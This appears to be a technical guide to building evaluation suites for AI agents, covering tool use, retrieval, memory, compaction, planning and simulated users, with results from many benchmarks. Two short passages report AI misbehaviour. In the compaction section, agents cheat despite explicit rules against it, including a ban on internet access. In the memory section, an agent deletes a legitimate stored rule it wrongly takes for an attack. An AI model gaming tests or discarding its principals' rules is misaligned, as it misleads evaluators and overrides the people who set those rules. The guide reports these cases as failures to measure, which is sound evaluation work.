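How the harness presents the tools can also change the result. Many models have a function-calling mode, in which they produce calls in a fixed structure. Alternatively, the harness can describe the tools in the prompt and extract the calls from ordinary text. Albayaydh and colleagues report that in one BFCL category, models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average in function-calling mode, against 21 with prompting. Evaluators who publish a score should state which method they used.

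The section scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), further training raised a small model's multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%. The same training lowered its irrelevance score, which measures how well the model recognises when it should not act, from 88.8% to 75.0% on non-live requests and from 81.1% to 74.4% on live ones. This is good evidence for scoring the decision to use a tool separately from the later steps.

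### Where BFCL goes beyond function calling

In the web search section, the agent has to write queries, judge the results, read pages and combine what it finds. Half of the tasks withhold the snippets, the short extracts that normally accompany search results. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B scored 57% with snippets and 36% without them. It attributes the remaining weakness of its own, smaller models mainly to their limited context windows, which can't hold long web pages, a problem that better function calling would not fix.

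In the memory section, the agent first handles a series of requests that fill its memory, then answers questions about the contents. Qwen3-235B scored 14.2% with a key-value store, where each item has a name, and 15.5% with a vector store, which finds items by similarity of meaning. With a running summary, it scored 47.1% on the same questions. Because the type of store can affect the score this much, a developer whose agent gets a low memory score should try another store before concluding that the model calls functions badly.

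LangChain would put such tasks under `retrieval` and `memory`. A team that borrows BFCL tasks for a `tool_use` category should use the first four sections and keep the other two for those categories.

### Measure wasted steps and calls

An agent can complete a task correctly and still take too long. To measure this, Trivedy and colleagues compare each run with an ideal trajectory, one that reaches the correct result without unnecessary actions. In a less efficient run of their weather example, the agent makes one unnecessary call and requests the time and weather separately instead of together.

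The table compares this run with the ideal one. The last two rows are hypothetical and show what each fault would do alone.

| Run | Steps | Calls | Seconds | Step ratio | Tool call ratio | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less efficient | 6 | 5 | 14 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 14/8 = 1.75 |
| Only the separate requests | 5 | 4 | – | 1.25 | 1 | – |
| Only the unnecessary call | 5 | 5 | – | 1.25 | 1.25 | – |

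The step ratio is the same for either fault, but the tool call ratio rises only when the agent makes an extra call. If the step ratio is high and the tool call ratio is 1, the developer should first check whether the agent runs independent calls in parallel.

Trivedy and colleagues also compute a solve rate, which is the expected number of steps divided by the time taken, or 0 if the run fails. The less efficient run scores 4/14 = 0.29 steps per second and the ideal run scores 4/8 = 0.5. Time depends on the model provider's servers as well as the agent, so the step and call ratios are better for finding faults in a harness.

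These ratios depend on which run is treated as ideal. If the harness had a tool for running code, one short program could make all four lookups, and the four-step run would no longer be ideal. For open-ended tasks, Trivedy and colleagues use the best run so far as the ideal and replace it when a better one appears. An agent that rereads a file after editing it has a worse ratio than one that doesn't, but it may make fewer mistakes. Trivedy and colleagues therefore compare efficiency only among models that are already accurate enough.

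### Write tests for each file operation

File operations are easy to test because a script can inspect the files afterwards. The following tasks cover the main ones:

| Operation | Example task | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Give the port number in `config.yaml`, which the tester has set to an unusual value | Compares the answer with that value |
| Write | Save a three-line note as `notes/today.txt` | Checks the path and contents, and that no other file has changed |
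| Edit | Change the web server's port from 8080 to 9090 in a file where the database also uses 8080 | Compares the whole file with the expected version |
| List | Count the CSV files in a folder that also contains `sales.csv.bak` | Compares the number |
| Search | Name the file that defines the function `parse_date`, among 200 files | Checks the path and that the agent used the search tool |
| Read in pages | Find the entry before the first gap in a 5,000-line log, with a tool that returns 500 lines at a time | Compares the entry with the expected one |

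In the edit task, an agent that replaces every "8080" will change the web server's port as requested but also break the database connection. A grader that only checks for "9090" would pass it, so the grader should compare the whole file.

The paging task asks the agent to find a gap, rather than the only line containing "ERROR", because the agent could find that line with one search and never read a second page. That would be a sensible solution, but it would not test paging. If the gap follows line 4,212, an agent that starts at the top must read nine pages to find it. An agent that treats the first page as the whole file will answer wrongly or report that there is no gap.

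Each test needs its own copy of the files, because otherwise an edit made in one test can change the result of a later one. LangChain creates a temporary directory for every test of its command-line coding agent. Tasks whose answer is spread over several files should be categorised as retrieval tests, because the agent may use every file tool correctly and still search in the wrong place.

### Does file handling need its own category?

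Every file operation is a tool call. To read a file, the agent has to choose the tool, supply a path, and read the result, the same steps it takes to fetch the weather for a city. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) treats files this way, including a file system among its benchmark's 36 sources of tools and grouping it with Notion and Slack under "Productivity".

File handling is worth testing as a separate category from tool calls if its failures need different repairs. Some can be repaired in the same way as failures with any other tool. If an agent writes `file` where the tool expects `path`, the developer can correct the tool description. But if the agent reads only the first page of a log, a better repair might be for `read_file` to add a notice such as "lines 1 to 500 of 5,000". If the agent overwrites a change that someone made after it last read the file, the developer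 could make the editing tool reject outdated edits. These last two repairs are specific to file tools and wouldn't help with, for example, a weather service.

The category also makes sense for LangChain because its developers can rewrite the file tools, which come with Deep Agents. They can't rewrite a customer's ordering system, so when an agent fails with a tool like that, they have to improve the general instructions or the way the harness reports errors. A company that only wants to choose a model controls neither kind of tool, and could reasonably combine the two categories.

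Maintainers can check whether `file_operations` should stay separate from `tool_use` by taking a few dozen of their own failed file tasks, noting the fix for each, and counting how many of the fixes would also have helped with other tools. If most would have, `file_operations` could become a tag within `tool_use`. The category may also stop being useful for comparing models once nearly all of them pass it, though its tests can still catch a change that breaks a file tool.

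### Combine single-step tests with long tasks

Good results on single steps don't guarantee good results on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. Over 20 steps, it will succeed only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Real agents can recover from some mistakes, and they can also fail in ways no single-step test covers, so a developer can't predict success on a long task by multiplying single-step scores.

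MCP-Atlas tests agents on longer tasks with real tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer an application's tools. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools. For each task, the agent gets 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them, but the request doesn't name any. A judging model compares the final answer with a list of facts and scores each fact 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. The agent passes if the average score is at least 0.75.

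One task asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising, and for the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent has to search for the paper, find the right database in Notion and query it, ignoring nine irrelevant tools. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate, so an agent could make every call correctly and still fail by reporting only one. Tests of the separate calls would not reveal this mistake. The agent would score 3/5 = 0.6, with full marks for the two facts about the paper, half marks each for the date and locality, and none for the tie.

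In May 2026, the best of 20 models passed 82.2% of the tasks and the weakest passed 40.2%. Bandi and colleagues had a judging model assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. It attributed 36.7% to tool calls, such as picking the wrong tool, supplying bad arguments, calling no tool or failing to recover from an error. It classed the other 63.3% as "cognitive" failures, such as stopping early, misunderstanding the task or combining results wrongly. The split depends partly on definitions, because the cognitive group includes misreading a tool's output, which is one of the seven steps of tool use above. Counting those failures as tool-use failures would raise that group's share to 44.3%.

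The causes of failure also differ between models. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped early in 36.3% of its failures, compared with 3.8% for its successor, Opus 4.7. The share of failures caused by combining results wrongly rose from 8.7% to 25.0%. As a share of all 1,000 tasks, early stopping fell from about 8% to under 1%, and wrong combination rose from about 2% to 5%. Opus 4.7 may get as far as combining results more often because it stops early less often. A test suite that checked only the tool calls would miss both changes.

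*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) presents Toolathlon, a smaller benchmark with 108 tasks and 604 tools from 32 applications. In one task, the agent has to find homework in an email inbox, download each student's latest program, run it and enter a grade in the course software. A script then checks the grades recorded there. MCP-Atlas grades only the answer, which works for finding information but would be risky for tasks that change records.

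Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at the time, completed 38.6% of Toolathlon's tasks. Later models have probably done much better, but the errors are still informative. A model's rate of tool-call errors did not correlate significantly with its success rate, perhaps because an error message can help the model correct itself. Very long tool outputs were a more consistent problem. They appeared in about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. A test suite should therefore include a few tools that return far more text than the agent needs, and should not fail a run just because one call returned an error.

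Long tasks take a lot of time to write and maintain. Each MCP-Atlas task took experts 4.6 hours on average. A Toolathlon task took four to six hours to build, and each round of checking took about five more. Tasks that use live services can also change without warning, for example when a website changes its data or rate limits. Toolathlon avoids some of these changes by running its own copies of applications such as the email server, and LangChain records real responses and replays them during tests.

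Most teams can run many single-step tests but only a few long tasks. When a long task fails, a developer can read the trajectory, find the first wrong decision and save the conversation up to that point as a new single-step test. This test will run in seconds after every change to the harness. It only checks that one decision, so the developer should also rerun the long task before treating the fault as fixed.

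## Write tests for retrieval, memory and summarisation

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book a delivery of printer paper. The booking form sends deliveries to gate 1 unless the agent enters another gate, and this company needs them at gate 14. Which ability the task tests depends on where the agent can find the gate number:

- **Retrieval:** the number is in a source that the agent has to search, such as a folder of warehouse documents.
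- **Memory:** the manager mentioned the number in an earlier session, and the agent or the harness saved it in a store that outlasts the session.
- **Compaction:** the manager mentioned the number earlier in the same run, and the harness has since replaced that part of the conversation with a summary.

If the number is still in the context window, the agent only has to notice it and use it.

### The same label can mean different tests

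The Deep Agents suite puts compaction tests under `summarization`. PinchBench uses "summarisation" in its everyday sense and lists it under `analysis`. In one of its tasks, the agent reads a technical PDF and explains it in simple language.

A compaction summary has to let a model continue the work, so an unfinished step or a rule that the user mentioned once can matter more than the main points a document summary would give. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex CLI's instruction for compaction, which is to write "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", including progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. An agent may explain PDFs well and still lose track of its task after compaction, so LangChain's category would be clearer if it were called `compaction`.

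"Memory" is just as ambiguous. PinchBench describes its `memory` category as "Context retrieval, knowledge management", but its leaderboard includes a task in which the agent stores information and recalls it across sessions. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, memory is a scratchpad that lasts for a single run. Inspect's documentation page *Deep Agent* recommends the scratchpad because its contents survive compaction, so a test of it would belong under LangChain's `summarization`. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), which introduced the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, counts accurate retrieval as one of four memory abilities.

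### Retrieval

A retrieval test needs more text than the agent can sensibly read in full, and an answer that it can't guess.

| Sub-skill | Example task | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing search terms | Find the gate for deliveries; the only relevant document calls it a "loading bay" | Compares the number |
| Choosing between searching and opening | Find one supplier's phone number in a list of 5,000 | Compares the number and checks that the agent didn't load the whole list |
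| Following a chain | Find the gate for Project Heron; one file names the project's team, another the team's building, and another the building's gate | Compares the number and checks which of the three facts appear in the trajectory |
| Combining lists | Name the approved suppliers that deliver on Fridays, using two files | Compares the set of names |
| Recognising a gap | Find the gate for a building that no document mentions | Passes if the agent reports that it found no answer |

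The extra check in the Project Heron task distinguishes two faults. If the agent never found the building, its search failed. If all three facts appear in the trajectory but the answer is wrong, the agent failed to combine them.

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, generates tasks like these automatically for its benchmark *Context-Bench*. A program fills a database with fictional people, pets, addresses and medical records. A model writes database queries, and running them produces the correct answers. The model then turns the queries into ordinary questions and the database into text files. The agent gets one tool to open files and another to search them for a pattern. Because every fact is fictional, a model can't answer from its training data. Letta can make the benchmark harder by writing more complex queries.

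When Letta launched the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 74.0%, at a total cost of $24.58. On Letta's February 2026 leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 83% for $38.75, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59% and cost $619.54, 16 times as much. Newer models have probably passed these scores, but the range of costs is a good reason to report cost beside accuracy in a retrieval category.

A different benchmark with nearly the same name, ContextBench, tests coding agents and also measures how precisely they retrieve lines of code. It uses the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the needed lines that the agent retrieved) with precision (the share of the retrieved lines that it needed). If a task needs 100 lines and the agent retrieves those and 300 others, recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and

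F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the most tasks, 53.0%, but its F1 was only 0.344. The models tended to favour recall over precision. Retrieving too much doesn't always make the answer worse, but it raises the cost and fills the context window sooner.

LangChain's newer suite has 30 retrieval tasks from a benchmark that Hollon and Chase call ContextBench. In each task, the agent has to find pieces of an answer in a collection of documents and combine them. This sounds more like Letta's benchmark than the coding one.

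### Saving and recalling memories

A memory is useful only if the agent or harness identifies something worth keeping, saves it in a usable form, finds it later and acts on it. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) similarly divides memory software into storage, extraction, retrieval and maintenance.

A basic test has two sessions. In the first, the manager complains that drivers keep arriving at the wrong entrance and remarks that everything should go to gate 14. The harness then clears the conversation but keeps the memory store. In the second, the manager asks the agent to book the printer paper delivery. To find where the memory was lost, the grader checks whether the store contained the gate number after the first session, whether the agent read it in the second, and whether the booking has gate 14.

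In a second version of the test, the tester writes the gate number into the store and runs only the booking session. LangChain's `memory` category includes tests like this. If the agent passes this version but fails the two-session one, it can recall memories but doesn't save the right ones.

The booking request is a better test than the question "Which gate do we use?" because the question would tell the agent that a preferred gate exists. *DolphinBench* (2026) makes this argument and tests memory entirely through actions. For example, it asks the agent to post an update in the team's channel instead of asking which messaging platform the team uses. To rule out impossible tasks and tasks that need no memory, it also ran an agent on every test twice and required the agent to succeed with the relevant history and fail without it. The best agent completed 70.67% of the tasks.

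An agent can also learn from its own earlier work. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, wrote 451 questions about what a web agent could learn from up to 500 previous runs, with a total length of about 115 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The questions cover five abilities:

- **Static recall:** what a page contains and where.
- **Dynamic tracking:** what changes after an action.
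- **Workflow knowledge:** the steps for a common job.
- **Gotchas:** problems that recur on a particular site.
- **Premise awareness:** recognising that a question assumes something untrue of this site.

Wu and colleagues found that the best model answered 14.1% of the questions without the history. To simulate perfect memory, they gave Codex only the runs that contained the answers, and it answered 89.7% of all questions but 51.7% of the gotcha questions. A low gotcha score is therefore weak evidence of a memory fault, because an agent may misread the right run after finding it. A suite's maintainers can find such cases by giving the agent the relevant record directly and checking whether it still fails.

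### Updating and forgetting

Facts change, and an agent with perfect recall may still act on an old one. These operations need their own tests:

| Operation | Example | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Update | The manager says that deliveries have moved from gate 14 to gate 9 | Checks that the next booking has gate 9 and that the store no longer gives 14 as current |
| Let a fact expire | "Use gate 3, but only this week" | Moves the date forward a fortnight and checks that the booking has the usual gate |
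| Forget on request | "Delete my home address" | Searches everything that a later session can read |
| Generalise | The manager corrects the gate on orders of paper, then toner, then chairs | Checks the gate on an order of lamps |
| Leave out | The manager says that it is raining | Checks that the store has not changed |

The deletion test should check saved conversations as well as the main memory file. Deep Agents saves the full conversation when it compacts a run, so an address may remain in the saved messages after the agent has removed it from `memories.md`.

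*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark built because earlier ones seldom tested changes to remembered information. In LoCoMo, a widely used set of questions about long conversations, 94% of the questions need evidence from at most two sessions. Memora simulates ten users' conversations over a week, a month or three months. The three-month histories average 1,991 sessions and 1,171 memory operations, of which 18% are updates and 19% are deletions.

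Each question has a list of facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated facts that it must leave out. The score is

FAMA = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), where λ = n_f / (n_p + n_f).

P is the share of the n_p required facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of the n_f outdated facts that it omits. Suppose a delivery note must give the supplier, the date and gate 9, and must not mention gate 14. A note that includes all three facts but also mentions gate 14 has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/4, so FAMA is 0.75. It would get full marks on a recall test. Even 0.75 is too high for a note that could send a driver to the wrong gate, so a test that grades actions should fail it.

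Deducting points for outdated facts changed the order of some memory systems. On the one-month histories, MemoryOS and A-Mem scored 112.8 and 112.0 out of 300 for including the right facts, and Nemori scored 105.4. After the deductions, Nemori was ahead with 90.0, compared with 84.4 for MemoryOS and 82.5 for A-Mem. The average deduction across the six systems grew from 18.2 points on the one-week histories to 29.5 on the three-month histories. All six used GPT-4o mini to write their answers, so newer models might do better.

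For each of three kinds of task, Uddin and colleagues also read 25 failures by the memory system that did best on it. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. When the system had to reproduce stored facts, 18 of the 25 failures happened because it retrieved only some of them. Deleting outdated memories more reliably would help with the recommendations but not with the incomplete answers.

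Letta's *Evaluating memory in production agents* describes tests of how well an agent maintains its memory. In one, the memory holds three dated corrections about office orders when another complaint arrives. Claude Fable 5 replaced them with a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth correction below the others. Letta runs each scenario once with a messy memory copied from a real agent and once with a tidied version, which shows how much the mess hurts performance.

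Letta also tests whether agents follow what they have stored. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a legitimate but unexplained rule in its memory for an attack and deleted it. Just before deleting the rule, the agent could have scored full marks on a question that only tested whether it remembered it.

### Compaction

In Deep Agents, compaction begins when the conversation fills 85% of the context window. The harness first replaces the text of old file edits with pointers to the files. If this doesn't free enough space, a model writes a summary of the user's goal, the files created and the next steps. If the summary leaves out a detail, the agent can look it up in the saved messages.

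*Context Management for Deep Agents* (Curme and Daugherty, 2026) describes two small tests of this process. One forces a summary mid-task and checks that the agent continues towards the original goal. The other places a fact early in the conversation, forces a summary and then sets a task that needs the fact. Since the fact is no longer in the context window, the agent has to find it in the saved messages. For the gate example, the grader should record whether the summary contained "14", whether the agent searched the saved messages and whether the booking was right.

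Compaction happens rarely in ordinary runs, so Curme and Daugherty suggest triggering it during tests when the context window is only 10–20% full. Early compaction may lower overall performance, but it gives developers more cases to compare. LangChain found this way that separate fields for the user's goal and the next steps improved the summary. LangChain also provides a tool that lets an agent compact its own conversation. A suite could test whether the agent uses it at a sensible moment, such as between two tasks rather than halfway through an edit.

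Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how well 12 models write these summaries:

1. An agent attempted each task three times, and the team kept 200 tasks that it solved every time.
2. The team cut one successful run of each task at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
3. The model under test rewrote the history up to that point at about a tenth of its length.
4. The original agent continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had used for the rest of the task.

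On average, 56.7% of the continuations succeeded. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, with 68.5%. The average success rates for web search and coding, in percent, moved in opposite directions as the cut came later:

| Cut at | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, without summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

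In the last column, the agent received neither the history nor a summary, but it could still see the code as it stood when the history was cut. It solved most of the tasks because much of its progress was in the files. A search agent's findings exist mainly in the conversation, so more depends on the summary as the findings accumulate. Tests of compaction on coding tasks should include a run without a summary, since otherwise a good score may be little evidence that the summary works.

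The 56.7% probably overstates the harm that compaction does in normal use. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, which a real harness would not need to compact, and the limit on actions left the agent few actions for looking things up again. A team that copies the design should also let the agent continue with its full history and the same action limit, because some of those runs may fail too.

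The way a run fails can also suggest what was wrong with a summary. The agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary omitted critical information. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in runs that stopped early with a failure (56.7%) than in runs that ran out of actions (46.0%).

Compaction did less damage to scores in longer, more realistic tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small models, with time limits of six to ten hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to the score. With early compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on research papers instead of about 0.60. These agents kept most of their work in files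 and had time to reread it.

The summaries still lost rules. The prompt for rebuilding a program contained three rules against cheating, one of which prohibited internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would not detect these losses.

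A compaction category therefore needs a task that states a rule against some action once, forces several summaries and then gives the agent a reason to break the rule. The grader should check both what the agent does and what the summary contains. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules during compaction can't explain how it started.

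Saving the old messages in a file did not raise the scores either, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on research papers. This may be because an agent has to suspect something is missing before it searches for it.

### When memories are files

Many harnesses store memories in ordinary files, as LangChain's calendar agent does, so the agent must use a tool call to read or search a file when it needs to recall something. An agent that searches badly may therefore score lower in both `retrieval` and `memory`. It may also score lower in `summarization` if compaction leaves a detail only in the saved messages.

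Files can also compete with dedicated memory systems. In Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), an agent using GPT-4o mini scored 74.0% on LoCoMo by searching the conversations in a file. Mem0, a company that makes a memory system, had reported 68.5% for its best version. The comparison has weaknesses. Letta is a competitor of Mem0, the two companies ran their tests separately, and Letta's file tools could search by meaning as well as by exact text.

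Wu and colleagues provide a larger comparison. Their simplest systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds stored passages similar to the question and gives them to a model.

| System | How it finds evidence | Correct (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard RAG | Similarity search over passages and notes | 48.5 | under 1 |
| AgentRunbook-R | A model writes queries for separate stores of pages, events and notes | 57.8 | 26 |
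| Codex | A coding agent searches the old runs as files | 69.3 | 182 |
| AgentRunbook-C | The same, with instructions, an index and search scripts | 72.5 | 124 |

The systems that search files were more accurate but much slower. They used GPT-5.4-mini to control the search, while AgentRunbook-R used Qwen3.5-9B. Some of their advantage in accuracy may therefore come from the model, or from searching repeatedly, rather than from storing memories as files.

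In *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate simulated spacecraft, an agent with organised memory (Mem0) did clearly better after a restart than one with RAG. Together, the three comparisons don't establish that either approach is better in general.

Two recent frameworks make such comparisons fairer. *HEAMS* (2026) keeps the agent and its way of using memory the same for every memory system. *Memory Tax* (2026) adjusts the systems so that each shows the model a similar share of its stored text. DolphinBench found that memory systems rank differently with different agents, so a developer should repeat the comparison with the agent that will use the memory.

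### Put the same fact in four places

Comparing a suite's `retrieval` score with its `memory` score doesn't show which ability is weaker, because one category may simply have harder tasks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGym*, address a similar problem with scores meant to separate memory from reasoning, retrieval and tool use. A team can do something simpler by using the same task in each category and moving only the fact it needs:

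1. **Current context:** the manager mentions gate 14 earlier in the conversation, and the passage is still in the window.
2. **Searchable file:** a warehouse document gives the gate number.
3. **Earlier session:** the manager mentions gate 14, and the harness then clears the conversation but keeps the memory store.
4. **Compacted passage:** the manager mentions gate 14, and the harness then forces a summary.

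The request, the model, the grader and the amount of unrelated text should stay the same across versions, and the request shouldn't hint at where the fact is. Each run needs a fresh memory store. A fifth version leaves the number out, so the agent should fail it. The team should repeat the test with many different facts, since a single gate number may be unusually easy or hard to find.

The following results are invented. Each of two agents attempts tasks based on 50 facts, and the table gives the number of successes.

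| Placement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | 48 | 48 |
| Searchable file | 45 | 31 |
| Earlier session | 30 | 30 |
| Compacted passage | 40 | 34 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |

Both agents would get 60% in a `memory` category. Agent A is good at finding facts in files, but according to its logs, it saved only 33 of the 50 facts. It later used 30 of those correctly, so its developer should work on what it saves. Agent B saved 48 facts but used only 30 of them correctly. That is 62.5%, almost the same as its success rate with files, so its developer should start with search.

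The compaction results support this diagnosis. For each agent, the summary kept 32 of the 50 facts, and the agent used 31 of those 32 correctly. Agent A found 9 of the 18 missing facts in the saved messages, and Agent B found 3. Better search should therefore help Agent B with files, memories and compacted passages.

With 50 facts, the difference between Agent A's scores of 48 and 45 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 45 and 30 is very unlikely to be.

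*AstroMemBench* made part of this comparison by testing agents in the same session and after a restart. After the restart, the agent Pi's score fell from 78.20 to 21.03 with its own compaction, from 82.74 to 53.03 with RAG, and from 81.70 to 65.28 with Mem0. RAG scored slightly higher than Mem0 within a session but much lower after the restart, so someone who tested only a single session would have picked the weaker system for long-term use.

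The test should also include rules, such as "never book a delivery for a Friday", because the agent may handle them differently from facts such as a gate number. If the booking form has a field for the gate, the agent has a reason to look for the number, but nothing in the form will prompt it to search for a rule about Fridays that it has lost.

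## Write tests for planning, asking questions and changing conditions

An agent can call every tool correctly and find every fact it looks for but still produce a useless result, for example by buying ten train tickets before asking who is coming. No single tool or part of the harness causes such a mistake, so categories based on those parts tend to leave it out. LangChain's Deep Agents suite has no category for planning or for events that happen while the agent works, and it groups clarifying questions with long dialogues under `conversation`.

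To test one of these abilities, a task needs a feature that stops the agent from succeeding without it:

| Ability | Task feature that forces it | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Limits on the whole result, such as a total budget | Every limit, with a pass only if all of them hold |
| Revising a plan | A change that arrives after the agent has made choices that depend on one another | The final result, including choices that the change affects indirectly |
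| Conversation | Facts or actions that only the user can supply | The final state of the database or device, and whether the simulated user followed its instructions |
| Asking for help | A gap that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing | Which gaps the agent asked about, and how many questions it wasted |
| Changing conditions | Events on a clock that keeps running while the agent works | The agent's actions and their timing |

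Most published scores for these abilities come from models from 2025 and early 2026, so the scores are better evidence about the tests than about what the best agents can do now.

### Planning

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to plan a one-day meeting for ten people. Everyone must reach the room by 10:00, the room must have a projector, and the total cost must be at most €1,500. The agent finds these options:

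- **Trains:** one arrives at 9:30 and costs €80 each; another arrives at 10:45 and costs €50 each.
- **Rooms beside the station:** €900 with a projector, €400 without.
- **Room across town:** €600 with a projector, 40 minutes away on foot or 20 minutes by taxi (€90 for the group).

The only plan that works is to take the early train, book the room across town and use the taxis, for a total of €1,490. Taking the later train and booking the €900 room would meet the budget and provide a projector, but everyone would be late. A grader that gave a third of a mark for each requirement met would still give the second plan two thirds.

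In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. They started with a simple outline, such as two cities and a date, and added the user's requirements. Then they added obstacles that the agent can discover only by using its tools, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day, or a coupon that makes a more expensive set of products cheaper overall. Finally, they adjusted the data to give each task exactly one best solution, so a script can grade it.

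For travel, the script checks eight aspects of feasibility, including opening hours, routes and costs, and separately checks whether the plan meets all of the user's requirements. A plan is fully correct only if it passes everything. A shopping cart must contain exactly the right products. The table gives results from January 2026, in percent:

| Model | Travel: feasibility | Travel: user's requirements | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right products | Shopping: fully correct |
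|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 84.8 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| o3 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 11.3 | 76.9 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 80.6 | 51.7 |

Most of GPT-5.2's drop from 88.5% on feasibility checks to 35.0% on fully correct plans is to be expected, because a correct plan must pass every check. If the model had an 88.5% chance of passing each of the eight feasibility checks and an 83.3% chance of meeting the user's requirements, all independently, it would produce a fully correct plan 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the partial scores could easily think that such an agent is nearly ready to book trips.

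Requirements also interact, as the train and room do in the meeting example. Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed runs of Claude Opus 4.5. The commonest problems, with 153 instances, concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of coupons. Another 107 involved a limit that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a flight with two seats left for a party of four. (One run could contain several problems.)

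This pattern had already appeared in an older benchmark, TravelPlanner. GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary in only 0.6% of the tasks, according to Albayaydh and colleagues, although it met individual constraints far more often. In the benchmark's error analysis, agents lost sight of the overall task while working on one part, skipped necessary lookups and lost track of which constraints they had already met.

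DeepPlanning gives the agent the whole request at the start, so it does not test whether an agent can revise a plan when something changes. In the meeting example, a tester could wait until the agent has booked everything, then cancel the room across town and offer a room with a projector beside the station for €700. The new plan costs exactly €1,500 if the agent also cancels the taxis, and €1,590 if it does not, so the grader should check all the bookings, not only the room.

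### Conversation with a simulated user

In τ-bench, a family of benchmarks from the customer-service software company Sierra, a second language model plays a customer with instructions the agent can't see. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which only the customer can operate the phone. For example, if the customer's mobile data doesn't work, the agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but it has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer does this with its own tools, and its replies depend on the state of a simulated phone. A script then checks whether the phone is in the right state.

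Barres and colleagues also ran two variants of these tasks:

- **No user:** the agent operates the phone itself and receives a written summary of the problem.
- **Known plan:** the agent receives the correct sequence of actions and only has to carry it out with the customer.

GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a customer than without one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower, so communication was probably a major obstacle. However, the tasks without a customer may have been easier partly because the written summary also stated what would count as success. Giving the agents the known plan also raised success, so working out what to do was a separate difficulty. A team with a low `conversation` score can use the same variants to check whether the conversation is the problem.

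Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 documents. The agent has to search these for the right policy, and sometimes learns from them that a tool exists. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed, so better search would have fixed only some of its failures. In the voice tasks, agents often misheard a name or email address, could not verify the caller and failed everything that followed. Voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks with realistic audio, while text models completed about 54% without reasoning and 85% with it.

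A check of the final state is reliable only if the expected answer is correct. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version from Princeton University, keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks and leaves out those with wrong answer keys, answers that break the airline's policy or ambiguous instructions. τ³-Bench also includes corrections to the older tasks.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

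A simulated customer might say it has turned off airplane mode when it hasn't. If the phone stays offline, the agent fails the task even though its instruction was right. Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found that the simulated user made errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 16% of the telecom ones. These errors prevented the agent from completing the task in 13% of the airline conversations and 6% of the telecom ones. Even a perfect agent would therefore have scored at most about 87% on the airline conversations they checked. The telecom user probably made fewer errors because its tools and the state of the phone limit what it can do.

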